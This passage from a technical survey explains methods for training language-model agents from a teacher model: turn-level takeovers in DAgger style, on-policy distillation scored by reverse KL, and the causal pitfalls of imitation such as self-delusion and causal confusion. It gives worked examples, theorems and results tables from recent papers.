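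As an example of a takeover, suppose a program crashes when its settings file is empty. The student reproduces the crash, opens `main.py`, and edits it in turn 3 to skip the settings if there aren't any. That stops the crash, but the fault is in `config.py`, which returns nothing for an empty file, so another part of the program still crashes.

The teacher takes over in turn 4. It searches for other code that reads the settings and finds the second crash. It then undoes the student's edit, makes `config.py` return an empty list of settings, and runs the tests. Training uses the whole transcript as context but applies the loss only to the teacher's turns. If the loss also covered turn 3, training would make the student more likely to repeat the bad edit.

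From this episode, the student can learn to look for other causes after a narrow fix and to undo an edit made in the wrong place. If the teacher had done the task from the beginning, it would probably have gone straight to `config.py` and shown neither. In full DAgger, the teacher would also show what it would have done in turn 3, so the student would learn to avoid the mistake as well as repair it. If the teacher had accepted the narrow fix and submitted it, training on its turns would have reinforced the mistake, unless a test caught it first.

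Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, used takeovers of this kind to train agents that fix software bugs. The student starts an attempt, a stronger model takes over partway through and finishes it, and only attempts that earn the environment's reward go into the training data. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), which builds on this work, adds that the switch comes at a random turn between 1 and 31 and that a filter removes attempts with repeated actions. Lauffer and colleagues concluded that agents need both full demonstrations and partly on-policy data.

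### Mixing teacher and student turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. They trained two small Qwen3 models to fix bugs in real software projects, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. At each turn, they chose at random whether the teacher or the student acted, and the teacher labeled the turn either way. In a second version, the student controlled the first part of the attempt and the teacher finished it. The table shows the share of 466 tasks that each model solved. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug reports with tests.

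| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| RL (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Teacher and student mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing did best at both model sizes. With the 4B student, it beat distillation by about 18 tasks. Chance could explain that gap on its own, but is a less likely explanation given that mixing also led at the other size. The comparison with RL is weak evidence because the RL run used only 293 training tasks.

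The SFT run also had less data. It used the 684 attempts in which the teacher's patch passed the tests, whereas the mixed methods collected 512 attempts in each of five rounds and kept those that ended in a valid submission. But this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. When Li and colleagues compared the methods at matched amounts of data on 100 of the test tasks, SFT peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while turn-by-turn mixing reached 26%.

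They also measured the mismatch directly by letting the 4B student work alone on 100 tasks and calculating the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher on the resulting transcripts. With SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Further imitation of the teacher's attempts therefore made the student less like the teacher in the situations the student reached. With mixing, the divergence stayed at about 0.10 after the initial fall.

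Much of what the 4B student learned from SFT was to submit a patch at all. The share of tasks on which it did so rose from 52% to 98%. Mixing left that share at 98%, so its extra gain came from better patches.

The method differs from DAgger in ways that matter for the theory. Each round trains only on a new batch of attempts instead of all the data so far. The teacher's share of the turns falls from 100% to 80% and then stays at 60%, although DAgger's guarantee requires the average share to go to zero. With a share of 60%, the student acts three times in a row only 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so the data contain few long stretches of the student acting alone. The version in which the student starts and the teacher finishes has many more of these stretches, but it scored lower. Perhaps the teacher can't rescue an attempt that has gone wrong for 20 turns, or most of the useful lessons come soon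 after a mistake.

### How long should the teacher stay in control?

*A Few Teacher Steps* tests this by varying how long the teacher takes over and measuring the teacher's cost. A student first trains on full demonstrations, then attempts the training tasks until a teacher takes over at a random turn. A fresh copy of the student then trains on both the demonstrations and the takeovers. The tests covered HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia; ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation; and OpenThoughts-TB-Dev, a set of 70 command-line tasks.

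The table compares takeovers with the strongest student that learned from demonstrations alone. Each row uses the shortest takeover that clearly improved on the initial student and did at least as well, on average, as the strongest demonstration-only student.

| Task | Teacher turns per takeover | Gain in accuracy (95% interval) | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | 0.5 points (0.1 to 0.9) | 20% |
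| Command line | 3 | 5.4 points (0.4 to 10.4) | 83% |
| ALFWorld | Until the end | 1.1 points (−1.5 to 3.8) | 5% |

The command-line result is the most impressive because it required only 760 takeovers. HotpotQA left less room for improvement, perhaps because attempts last at most five turns and errors have little time to build up. The accuracy gain on ALFWorld could be zero.

Very short takeovers save little money, because the teacher has to read the student's whole transcript before its first turn, and providers then charge much less for text they have just processed. On the command-line tasks, going from one teacher turn to three added 11% to the cost and 7.8 points to the score. Letting the teacher continue to the end cost more and gave no clear improvement over three turns. By the end, most of the transcript is the teacher's own work, and the student may never see such situations when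 it works alone.

Long takeovers can even lower the student's accuracy. In one HotpotQA experiment, the teacher took over only when the student had failed, and the researchers kept only the successful rescues. Dropping everything after the teacher's third turn removed just 1.6% of the training tokens but raised accuracy by 0.34 points. The researchers suspect that long rescues often show the teacher struggling before it succeeds, which is a poor example to copy. Taking over only after failures also cut the teacher's cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld, but it requires a way to check answers during training.

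### Correcting only the first mistake

Random takeovers can begin before the student has done anything wrong. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, have the teacher look for the mistake instead. (They call their method SCoRe. It has nothing to do with Kumar and colleagues' SCoRe, which uses RL over two attempts and no teacher.)

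In Lyu and colleagues' method, the student finishes a task and the teacher reads the whole attempt, which makes it easier to catch a mistake that only becomes apparent later. If the answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest wrong step and replaces it, and the student continues from there. The teacher can make up to five corrections. The researchers keep the corrected attempt only if it succeeds. This filters out many bad corrections, although a student can still succeed despite one.

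In the coding example, the teacher would replace the bad edit in turn 3 with a good one. This teaches the student how to avoid the mistake in an attempt that is otherwise its own, but not how to undo the mistake, because the bad edit is no longer in the transcript.

After SFT on these corrected attempts, Lyu and colleagues ran RL from the point just before each original mistake. The student receives the full reward for a correct final answer. Otherwise, it receives 0.5 for matching the teacher's correction, or 0.1 for a well-formed step that differs from the original mistake. Starting late makes attempts shorter and the gradient less noisy.

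They tested a 7-billion-parameter student on eight sets of maths and factual questions. Imitating full demonstrations gave an average score of 43.0, and SFT on corrected attempts gave 46.1. Adding the RL stage raised this to 52.3, slightly above the 72-billion-parameter teacher's 51.1. Ordinary RL after imitation reached 48.2. Two-thirds of the improvement over imitation came with the RL stage, so the teacher's corrections don't account for all of it. The teacher's work also helped the RL stage, because the final score fell to 48.4 without the late starting points.

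Lyu and colleagues also prove that errors grow in proportion to $H$ under their method. The proof assumes that the student already has a low error rate in its own situations, which is what the training is meant to achieve. It also counts wrong steps rather than failed tasks, so a mistake that ruins the whole task counts no more than a harmless one. They acknowledge that the result doesn't guarantee that the mismatch goes away in practice.

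### Can noise replace the live teacher?

If someone keeps nudging the steering wheel while an expert drives, the recordings show how the expert gets the car back on course, even though no learner has driven yet. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) analyses this idea for continuous control, which covers robots and other machines whose movements vary smoothly.

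One method adds random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, but records the actions the expert intended. Some demonstrations have no added noise. All the data can come from one session before training, and the expert doesn't have to answer any more questions after that.

In the worst systems of this kind, a learner that sees only clean demonstrations makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the attempt, whatever the learning algorithm. With an equal mix of clean and noisy demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of the form

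$$E_{\text{own}} \le C \, \frac{H}{\sigma^2} \, E_{\text{demo}},$$

where $E_{\text{own}}$ is the squared error when the learner acts alone, $E_{\text{demo}}$ is its squared error on the demonstrations, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $C$ depends on the system. The learner's mistakes affect the machine through its actions, just as the noise does. The deviations that would grow fastest are therefore the ones that noisy demonstrations cover best.

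On a simulated running robot, adding enough noise to the expert's actions worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than adding noise, because the early learners performed so badly that the situations they reached weren't very useful. Recording the noisy actions as if the expert had intended them led to very poor performance.

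The theorem requires smooth dynamics, noise below a certain size, and an expert that recovers from small disturbances. It doesn't apply to text, where small disturbances may not exist. For example, changing "is" to "isn't" reverses the meaning of a sentence. The nearest equivalent for text would be to insert random wrong turns into a teacher's attempt, let the teacher continue, and train only on the teacher's turns. Li and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues, and *A Few Teacher Steps* don't test this, because they take the mistakes from the student.

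For text too, a teacher may not need to correct the learner again after each round of training, as long as the data include the kinds of mistake that the learner makes. *A Few Teacher Steps*, for example, collected its takeovers in a single round from one fixed student. But Kumar and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, since training on one collection of mistakes made their model worse at correcting its own.

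## When does a teacher's grading of the student's text beat the teacher's own examples?

In DAgger, the teacher has to write a corrected turn or the rest of an attempt. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole answer, and the teacher only supplies the probability it would have given to each token. This is faster than writing because a model can compute these probabilities for a finished text in a single pass, while writing the text takes a pass for every token.

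### How the grading works

One round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, as in RL.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the answer and returns $\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, its probability for each token the student wrote, given the student's text up to that point.
3. Each token gets the score $\ln(p_T / p_S)$, where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability for that token and $p_S$ is the student's.
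4. A policy-gradient update uses this score as the token's weight.

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.003. The score is ln(0.003/0.6) = −5.3, so the update makes the token much less likely. If the student gives a token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is +0.59. Averaged over the student's own answers, the score is minus the reverse KL divergence, so raising it moves the student towards the teacher in situations that the student reaches.

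In an example from Thinking Machines, a small student model answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treats the question as arithmetic. The teacher penalises the tokens that start the wrong line of reasoning by giving them low probabilities. It doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, which is easy to predict from the text before it. The penalty falls close to the cause of the mistake, whereas RL with one score per answer would spread it over every token.

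SFT on the teacher's text minimises the forward KL divergence. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* points out that the usual comparison between the two methods therefore changes both the source of the text and the direction of the divergence. The direction alone can matter, since *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites matched comparisons in maths where reverse KL scored 2.45 points higher than forward KL on average. In one setting, though, the reverse-KL models put too much probability on a few continuations and wrote much longer answers.

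### Accuracy and cost

The method dates from 2023. That year, Agarwal and colleagues introduced generalized knowledge distillation, which trains on the student's outputs and allows a choice of divergences, and Gu and colleagues introduced MiniLLM, which uses reverse KL. The method attracted more attention in 2025, after the Qwen team reported the results below for an 8-billion-parameter student. AIME is a maths competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

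| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' text | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation produced a better model than RL in 1,800 hours of computing time, a tenth of what RL took. That figure presumably excludes the time needed to train the teacher first.

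Thinking Machines tried to reproduce this result. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on QwQ-32B's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. They estimated that SFT would need about two million prompts to reach 70%. By this estimate, distillation needs a ninth as much computation as SFT if the teacher's answers already exist, and a thirtieth as much if someone has to generate them.

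These savings are less certain than they sound, because the SFT figure is an extrapolation and the two methods had different teachers. The SFT data came from QwQ-32B, but Thinking Machines graded the student with Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the student's own base model, because it worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B. SFT on Qwen3-8B's answers might have done just as well.

In another experiment, Thinking Machines ran RL on the base model and then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base. The copy reached the teacher's accuracy in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than RL had needed, and with 50 to 100 times less computation, because it only had to learn a strategy that RL had already found by trial and error. The experiment doesn't show whether SFT on the teacher's answers would have been equally quick.

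### Merging specialists

Several companies use the method to combine specialist models into one. They typically train copies of a model separately on areas such as coding and conversation. A student then answers prompts from every area, and the specialist for each area grades the answers. The student learns from twelve specialists in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), seven in *Motif 3* (2026), five in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) and two in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), DeepSeek and NVIDIA also combine specialists this way.

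Adding specialist teachers needn't add much computation, because only one grades each answer. Solar's developers keep one teacher on the GPUs at a time and swap in the others from ordinary memory. Motif's developers turn off the automatic checks on answers during this stage, so the teachers' probabilities are the only training signal.

Solar's developers decided against SFT on the specialists' answers because of exposure bias. KAT-Coder's developers add that tuning on one area after another tends to improve one skill at the expense of another. Both reasons are plausible, but some evidence weighs against them. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned off-policy distillation matched on-policy distillation. In the same study, averaging the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gain without further training.

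### When the student can copy the teacher exactly

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested whether grading adds anything when the teacher is realizable, meaning that the student can represent it exactly. They ran RL on a base model to produce the teacher, then trained the original base model either by SFT on the teacher's answers or by on-policy distillation. This teacher is realizable because its parameters are one possible setting of the student's.

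The tests covered three kinds of maths problem. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1. GSM8K contains school word problems, and DeepScaleR contains harder, competition-style problems. The student models had between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

On all three tasks, SFT matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. This agrees with a theorem by Foster, Block and Misra that, with a realizable teacher, interaction doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case. It also suggests that compounding errors weren't a serious problem for SFT on these tasks, since the SFT students should otherwise have fallen behind.

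SFT did much worse when the student couldn't copy the teacher. For Countdown, Zhang and colleagues trained the student on ready-made correct solutions. For GSM8K, the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which is far larger than the student and gets over 95% right. Both students fell well short of their teachers, even though the demonstrations were about as good as those from the RL-trained teachers or better.

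In these experiments, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare on-policy distillation with SFT using the same unrealizable teacher, so they rely on earlier work for the claim that distillation does better with such a teacher. Li, Qiang and colleagues did make this comparison in their bug-fixing experiments, but distillation beat SFT by only 0.5 and 2.8 percentage points, which is weak support for the claim.

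### Two methods, one of which the student can't learn

Suppose a type of problem has two good solution methods, A and B. The teacher uses A 98% of the time and B 2% of the time, and makes almost no mistakes with either. The student can carry out B but gets A wrong in 99 attempts out of 100. For simplicity, assume that training can change only $q$, the probability that the student tries A.

SFT on the teacher's answers minimises

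$$-0.98 \ln(0.01q) - 0.02 \ln(1-q).$$

The factor of 0.01 only adds a constant, so it doesn't move the minimum from $q = 0.98$. The student therefore tries A as often as the teacher does and gets 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 = 3% of the problems right. More demonstrations won't help, because they only bring $q$ closer to 0.98.

Suppose the student now writes the answers and the teacher grades them. A correct use of B is rare in the teacher's own answers, with a probability of 0.02 and a logarithm of −3.9. Garbled versions of A are much rarer, with an assumed probability of one in a million and a logarithm of −13.8.

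To find the best $q$, let $c_A$ be the average of $\ln \pi_\theta - \ln \pi_T$ over whole answers when the student always uses A, and $c_B$ the same for B. The reverse KL divergence is then

$$q\,c_A + (1-q)\,c_B + q \ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $q/(1-q) = e^{c_B - c_A}$. Here $c_A$ is about 13.6 and $c_B$ is 3.9, so $q$ is about 0.00006. The student uses B almost every time and gets 99.99% of the problems right, even though its choice of method is nearly the opposite of the teacher's.

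A cleverer learner could throw away the demonstrations of A and keep those of B. But it would have to know which ones to keep, and it would still need 50 demonstrations to get one useful example. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method of learning from a fixed set of demonstrations can avoid this cost in general. They define

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy that the student can represent. In the example, $C$ = 1/0.02 = 50. With $N$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of possible student policies, there are problems on which the expected loss is at least a constant times $C \ln|\Pi| / N$, up to a limit.

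The proof uses questions with three possible answers. The teacher nearly always gives the first, which is correct but impossible for the student to produce. The student can produce the second or third, only one of which is correct, and the teacher gives that one with probability $1/C$. Demonstrations of the first answer don't show which of the other two is correct.

Suppose there are 100 such questions, with $C = 50$ and ten demonstrations for each. For 82% of the questions (0.98¹⁰), none of the ten demonstrations shows an answer that the student can use. The student has to guess on those and gets about 41% of all the questions wrong. If it can ask for the teacher's probability of the second answer, the result is either 0.02 or 0, so one query per question is enough to find the right answer.

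Each question here involves only one decision, so compounding errors play no role. The proof also doesn't rule out learning from demonstrations. A developer with a cheap teacher and a way to recognise answers the student can learn could generate 50 times as many answers and discard most of them.

### When the teacher's grades can be trusted

The teacher's probability measures what the teacher would write, which isn't the same as what is correct. Zhang and colleagues work out when this difference is harmless. They split the teacher's grade into three parts:

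$$\log \pi_T(y \mid x) = \alpha\, r(x,y) + h(x,y) + b(x).$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $\alpha$ measures how strongly the grade depends on it, and $h$ represents the teacher's other preferences, such as a preference for short answers. The term $b$ depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect the choice between answers. If the student's average grade is within $\epsilon$ of the best it could achieve, its reward is at most $(\epsilon + \delta)/\alpha$ below that of the student policy with the highest reward. Here $\delta$ is the largest advantage that $h$ gives any student policy with such a near-best grade over the highest-reward policy.

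The teacher can have preferences unrelated to correctness, as long as they don't favour worse policies among those the student can reach. For instance, a preference for short answers may not matter much if the student can only solve the problems with long ones.

In the two-method example, garbled A scores 9.9 lower than B, so the grade follows correctness closely. If the teacher garbled A in the same way 2% of the time, the grades would be about equal and the student would try A on roughly half the problems. The dangerous mistakes are therefore fluent ones that the teacher also makes.

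The two-method example also assumes that the grade covers the whole answer. Most implementations use a discount factor of zero, so each token is credited only with its own score. Suppose the student's first word commits it to a method. The teacher starts on A 98% of the time, so if the student does so less often, the first word of A gets a positive score. The low scores come later, on the garbled tokens, and don't reduce that word's credit. Unless shared parameters link the first word to the later tokens, training moves the student towards starting on A 98% of the time, just as SFT does.

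Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, note that the exact gradient would add up the later scores. Thinking Machines tried including them and found no improvement. Such early commitments may be rare in their tasks, or the extra noise may cancel the benefit. Either way, the theory for whole answers doesn't fully describe the method people use.

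### Learning from a weaker teacher

Bao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on maths problems. The teachers were RL-trained models from the same family. When teacher and student shared a base model, SFT on the teacher's answers came within one point of on-policy distillation. This supports Zhang and colleagues' result with larger models.

Grading beat examples by a wide margin when a small teacher taught a large student. The 0.5B teacher solved 39.8% of the test problems. The 14B student scored 77.7% after on-policy distillation from this teacher, and 28.4 points lower after training on the teacher's answers.

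This gap arises because SFT trains the student to copy a teacher that is worse than the student already is. In a related test, one pass over the small teacher's answers lowered the student's accuracy by 32 points. Realizability doesn't explain the gap, since a 14B model can presumably imitate a 0.5B model well. On-policy distillation starts from the student's own answers and shifts their probabilities, so the student can pick up some of what the teacher learned from RL before it loses its own abilities.

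This works only if training stops in time. The 77.7% is the best score during the run, and with the smallest teachers, accuracy clearly fell after the peak. Whenever accuracy fell, the teacher's grades for the student's answers kept rising. A low reverse KL always means behaviour to which the teacher gives high probability, which is why Thinking Machines call the score "unhackable", but a weak teacher also gives high probability to many wrong answers. RL directly on the student still beat learning from any weaker teacher, so the reason to use a small teacher is that one RL run can serve several larger models.

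### Failures with stronger teachers

A higher-scoring teacher can also fail to help the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports experiments in which the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. When the teacher was a copy of the student trained further with RL, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. When the teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version, which scored slightly higher than that copy, the student didn't improve.

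Using the same 7B model as a teacher for the RL-trained copy lowered the copy's accuracy to about its level before RL, although the teacher scored higher than the copy had. The 7B model and the original 1.5B model had gone through the same training, and the researchers conclude that the smaller model could learn nothing new from the larger one. After further RL, the 7B model became a useful teacher. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of this comparison on AIME and got gains of 7.8 points from the 7B teacher with further RL and 2.1 points from the one without. A 1.5B student probably can't copy either teacher exactly, so realizability alone doesn't explain the difference.

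Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, found a similar contrast in maths and code. After 200 updates, the distillation loss had fallen by an average of 96.2% with teachers made by training the student with RL, but by only 25.1% with larger teachers. They also proved that a student can recover a teacher that starts close enough to it. In most of these experiments, the teacher that the student can represent is also the one closest to it. SFT's success in Zhang and colleagues' tests may therefore be due as much to the teacher being close to the student as to the student being able to represent it.

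Whether the teacher knows the answers matters less. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes distillation on 7,000 maths problems the teacher had got wrong. A teacher with extra post-training still improved the student, while a teacher from the student's own training recipe didn't help even on problems it had solved. Thinking Machines also found that training on 5,120 of the student's attempts at a single maths problem was enough for the student to nearly match the teacher on AIME. In these cases the student seems to learn a general way of working through problems, since there were few or no correct answers to learn.

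SFT before distillation can help when the two models write very differently. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 1.7B student that first trained on 200,000 answers from a 4B teacher ended up more accurate than one that began with distillation. But Bao and colleagues found that with weak teachers, a similar first stage lowered their 14B student's score by 19.4 points. Both results make sense if SFT moves the student towards the teacher's level, whether that is above or below its own.

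Having the teacher grade only answers that the student wrote once, before training, can work better than sampling new answers throughout training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports this result when the student and teacher initially agreed on few of their likely tokens. With continual sampling, the student's long answers could drift further and further from anything the teacher would write.

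The teacher also becomes less useful as the student's answers get longer. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports the best results with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late in the run, starting with the last tokens of the answers. In the same paper, when the teacher took over an unfinished answer after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, its continuation was right 37 percentage points more often than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points, even though the compounding-error argument implies that students most need help in long attempts.

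## Can a model mistake its own words for evidence?

A person who writes a demonstration usually knows things that aren't in the prompt, whereas a teacher model grading a student's text reads the same words as the student. The person may have read the paper that the question is about, or looked at today's menu. A model trained on that person's text learns to treat each word as a clue to what the writer knew, and it makes mistakes when it treats its own words the same way. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). They open with an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu, switches to tacos when the customer corrects it, and goes back to cheeseburgers the next time the customer asks.

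### Two boxes and one prize

The smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. Each arrangement is equally likely. A teacher knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize and $a$ the number of the box the teacher opens. A student watches many rounds without knowing $\theta$ in advance.

In half of the rounds the teacher opens box 1 and finds the prize, and in the other half the teacher opens box 2 and finds the prize. If the teacher opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

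$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

This is correct as long as the teacher is choosing. When the student plays, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it imitates the teacher by picking a box at random, say box 1. If it applies the same rule to its own choice, its probability that the prize is in box 1 goes from 1/2 to 1 before it has opened anything. If it had picked box 2, it would have become equally sure of box 2.

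The position of the prize is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the teacher's action and its outcome. It doesn't influence the student's pick. In causal inference, an action that someone sets without regard to its usual causes is an intervention, written $do(a)$. To update on an intervention, we leave out the factor for how likely the teacher was to choose $a$ in each arrangement. Both arrangements then keep the probability they had before, so $P(\theta{=}1 \mid do(a{=}1)) = 1/2$. The chance of a prize comes from the adjustment formula, which averages over the hidden cause:

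$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a{=}1)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a{=}1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

Conditioning on the choice would replace $P(\theta)$ with $P(\theta \mid a{=}1)$, giving weights of 1 and 0 and an answer of 1. An agent can still learn from what happens after it acts. For example, once the box is open and the student sees a frog in it, the student knows where the prize is.

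The recordings don't show which calculation is right. If a host always put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, the recordings would look the same, but choosing box 1 would guarantee that the prize was there.

The student also matches the teacher's behaviour perfectly by the usual measure, KL divergence. Both open each box half the time, so the divergence is zero, but the student wins only half as often as the teacher. A small divergence guarantees a small loss of reward only if the reward depends solely on the prompt and the response.

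*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in text. A model has too little information to identify a paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author have usually checked, so in human text the name is good evidence. The model may therefore continue the text as if Maxwell were the author.

### How a wrong choice confirms itself

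Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, or "arms". The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The teacher knows which arm is best but chooses it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The student sees its own choices and payouts but doesn't know which arm is best.

Suppose the student tries arm 3. The table shows what happens to the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any one other arm.

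| Result | If the choice counts as evidence | If it counts as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 pays out | Multiplied by 18 | Multiplied by 3 |
| Arm 3 doesn't pay out | Multiplied by 2 | Divided by 3 |

A teacher is six times as likely to choose an arm if it is the best one, so conditioning on each choice multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is best by six. Seeing the pull fail divides those odds by only three. After one failed pull, the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 8%.

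Arm 1 was the best arm in the simulated games. When the student conditioned on its own choices as evidence, it settled on arm 1 in only one of three games. In another it settled on arm 2, and in the third it chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. When the student treated its choices as interventions in three games, it tried more arms early on and chose arm 1 in 14 of the 15 rounds that made up the last five of each game.

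In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar game for 2,000 rounds, with 100 trials at each setting. They varied how often the teacher made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. With interventions, the student eventually matched the teacher whenever the feedback carried any information. With conditioning, a small change in either rate could turn success into complete failure. When that happened, the student kept repeating its first random choice and was right in one game out of five.

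If feedback is wrong only 5% of the time, a failure divides the odds by 19. This outweighs the factor of six from the choice, which is probably why the student moves on. A less reliable teacher also helps, because its choices are weaker evidence. Both groups calculated the student's probabilities exactly instead of training a network, so the failures don't come from too little data or too small a model.

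### Factual and counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a network to treat its actions as interventions. It requires a teacher who knows the hidden cause and is present during training:

1. Draw a task at random, such as a position for the prize, and tell only the teacher.
2. The student gives a probability to each possible action and samples one of them.
3. The teacher names the action it would take at this point. The student's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that action.
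4. The student's own action goes ahead, and the teacher's has no further effect.
5. The environment responds, and the student's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that response.
6. The episode continues from there.

Step 3 is counterfactual teaching because the student learns from an action nobody took, whereas step 5 is factual because the response really happened.

Suppose the student can open a box twice, and the prize stays in the same place. In training, it opens box 1 without knowing where the prize is and finds a frog half the time, so it learns to expect a prize with probability 1/2. After a frog, the teacher's label for the next round is box 2, and the student learns to switch. Its own choices carry no information about $\theta$ during training, so it minimises the loss by ignoring them and using the results.

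One can't do this with recordings. If the recorded teacher opened box 1 and the student picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. A recording in which the teacher opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 2 that time. The teacher always opens the box with the prize, so no number of recordings would include a frog. Ortega and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations can't solve the problem without assumptions about the hidden cause.

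Such assumptions are sometimes enough. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) presents an algorithm that uses a causal diagram to determine whether imitation can succeed when teacher and student observe different things. A simpler remedy, where possible, is to show the student what the teacher saw. Once the student can see $\theta$, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. For a question about a paper, this could mean putting the paper in the prompt.

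### Is this just DAgger?

In counterfactual teaching, as in DAgger, the student acts and the teacher labels the situations the student reaches. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but say the methods address different problems. DAgger corrects a student that makes errors in unfamiliar situations, so its benefit shrinks as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's actions. Self-delusion remains even if the student predicts the teacher perfectly, because the teacher knows more than the student.

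The two approaches differ more in how they explain the problem than in how they fix it. Swamy and colleagues point out that counterfactual teaching with this loss is equivalent to Forward, an interactive algorithm that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. They also tested ordinary DAgger on simulated robots with a hidden target speed. In one task, the teacher knew the speed, while the learner saw only whether it was too fast or too slow. Giving the learner a memory of the last five steps, which should help it work out the target, made behaviour cloning worse because the learner tended to repeat its previous actions. The same memory did DAgger little harm and eventually made its predictions of the teacher more accurate. Each result comes from only four runs.

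Their theorem requires that the learner can eventually identify the hidden context and that it can recover from its early mistakes. An on-policy learner's average reward can then approach the teacher's over a long attempt, whereas an off-policy learner may keep losing reward because of its early mistakes. A model that answers a factual question in one go doesn't meet the first requirement, because it gets no outside feedback between tokens. It can learn at most not to count its own guess as evidence.

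### When more information makes driving worse

A related problem can occur even if the learner sees everything the teacher saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so a learner may come to brake only when the light is on. At a crossing, it sees the pedestrian but doesn't brake, because the light is off. A learner that can't see the dashboard has to use the pedestrian instead, and drives better.

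They tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to what the learner could see, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. The learners with the extra information predicted held-out demonstrations well but needed far more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never did. The researchers also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V:

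| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on recorded driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

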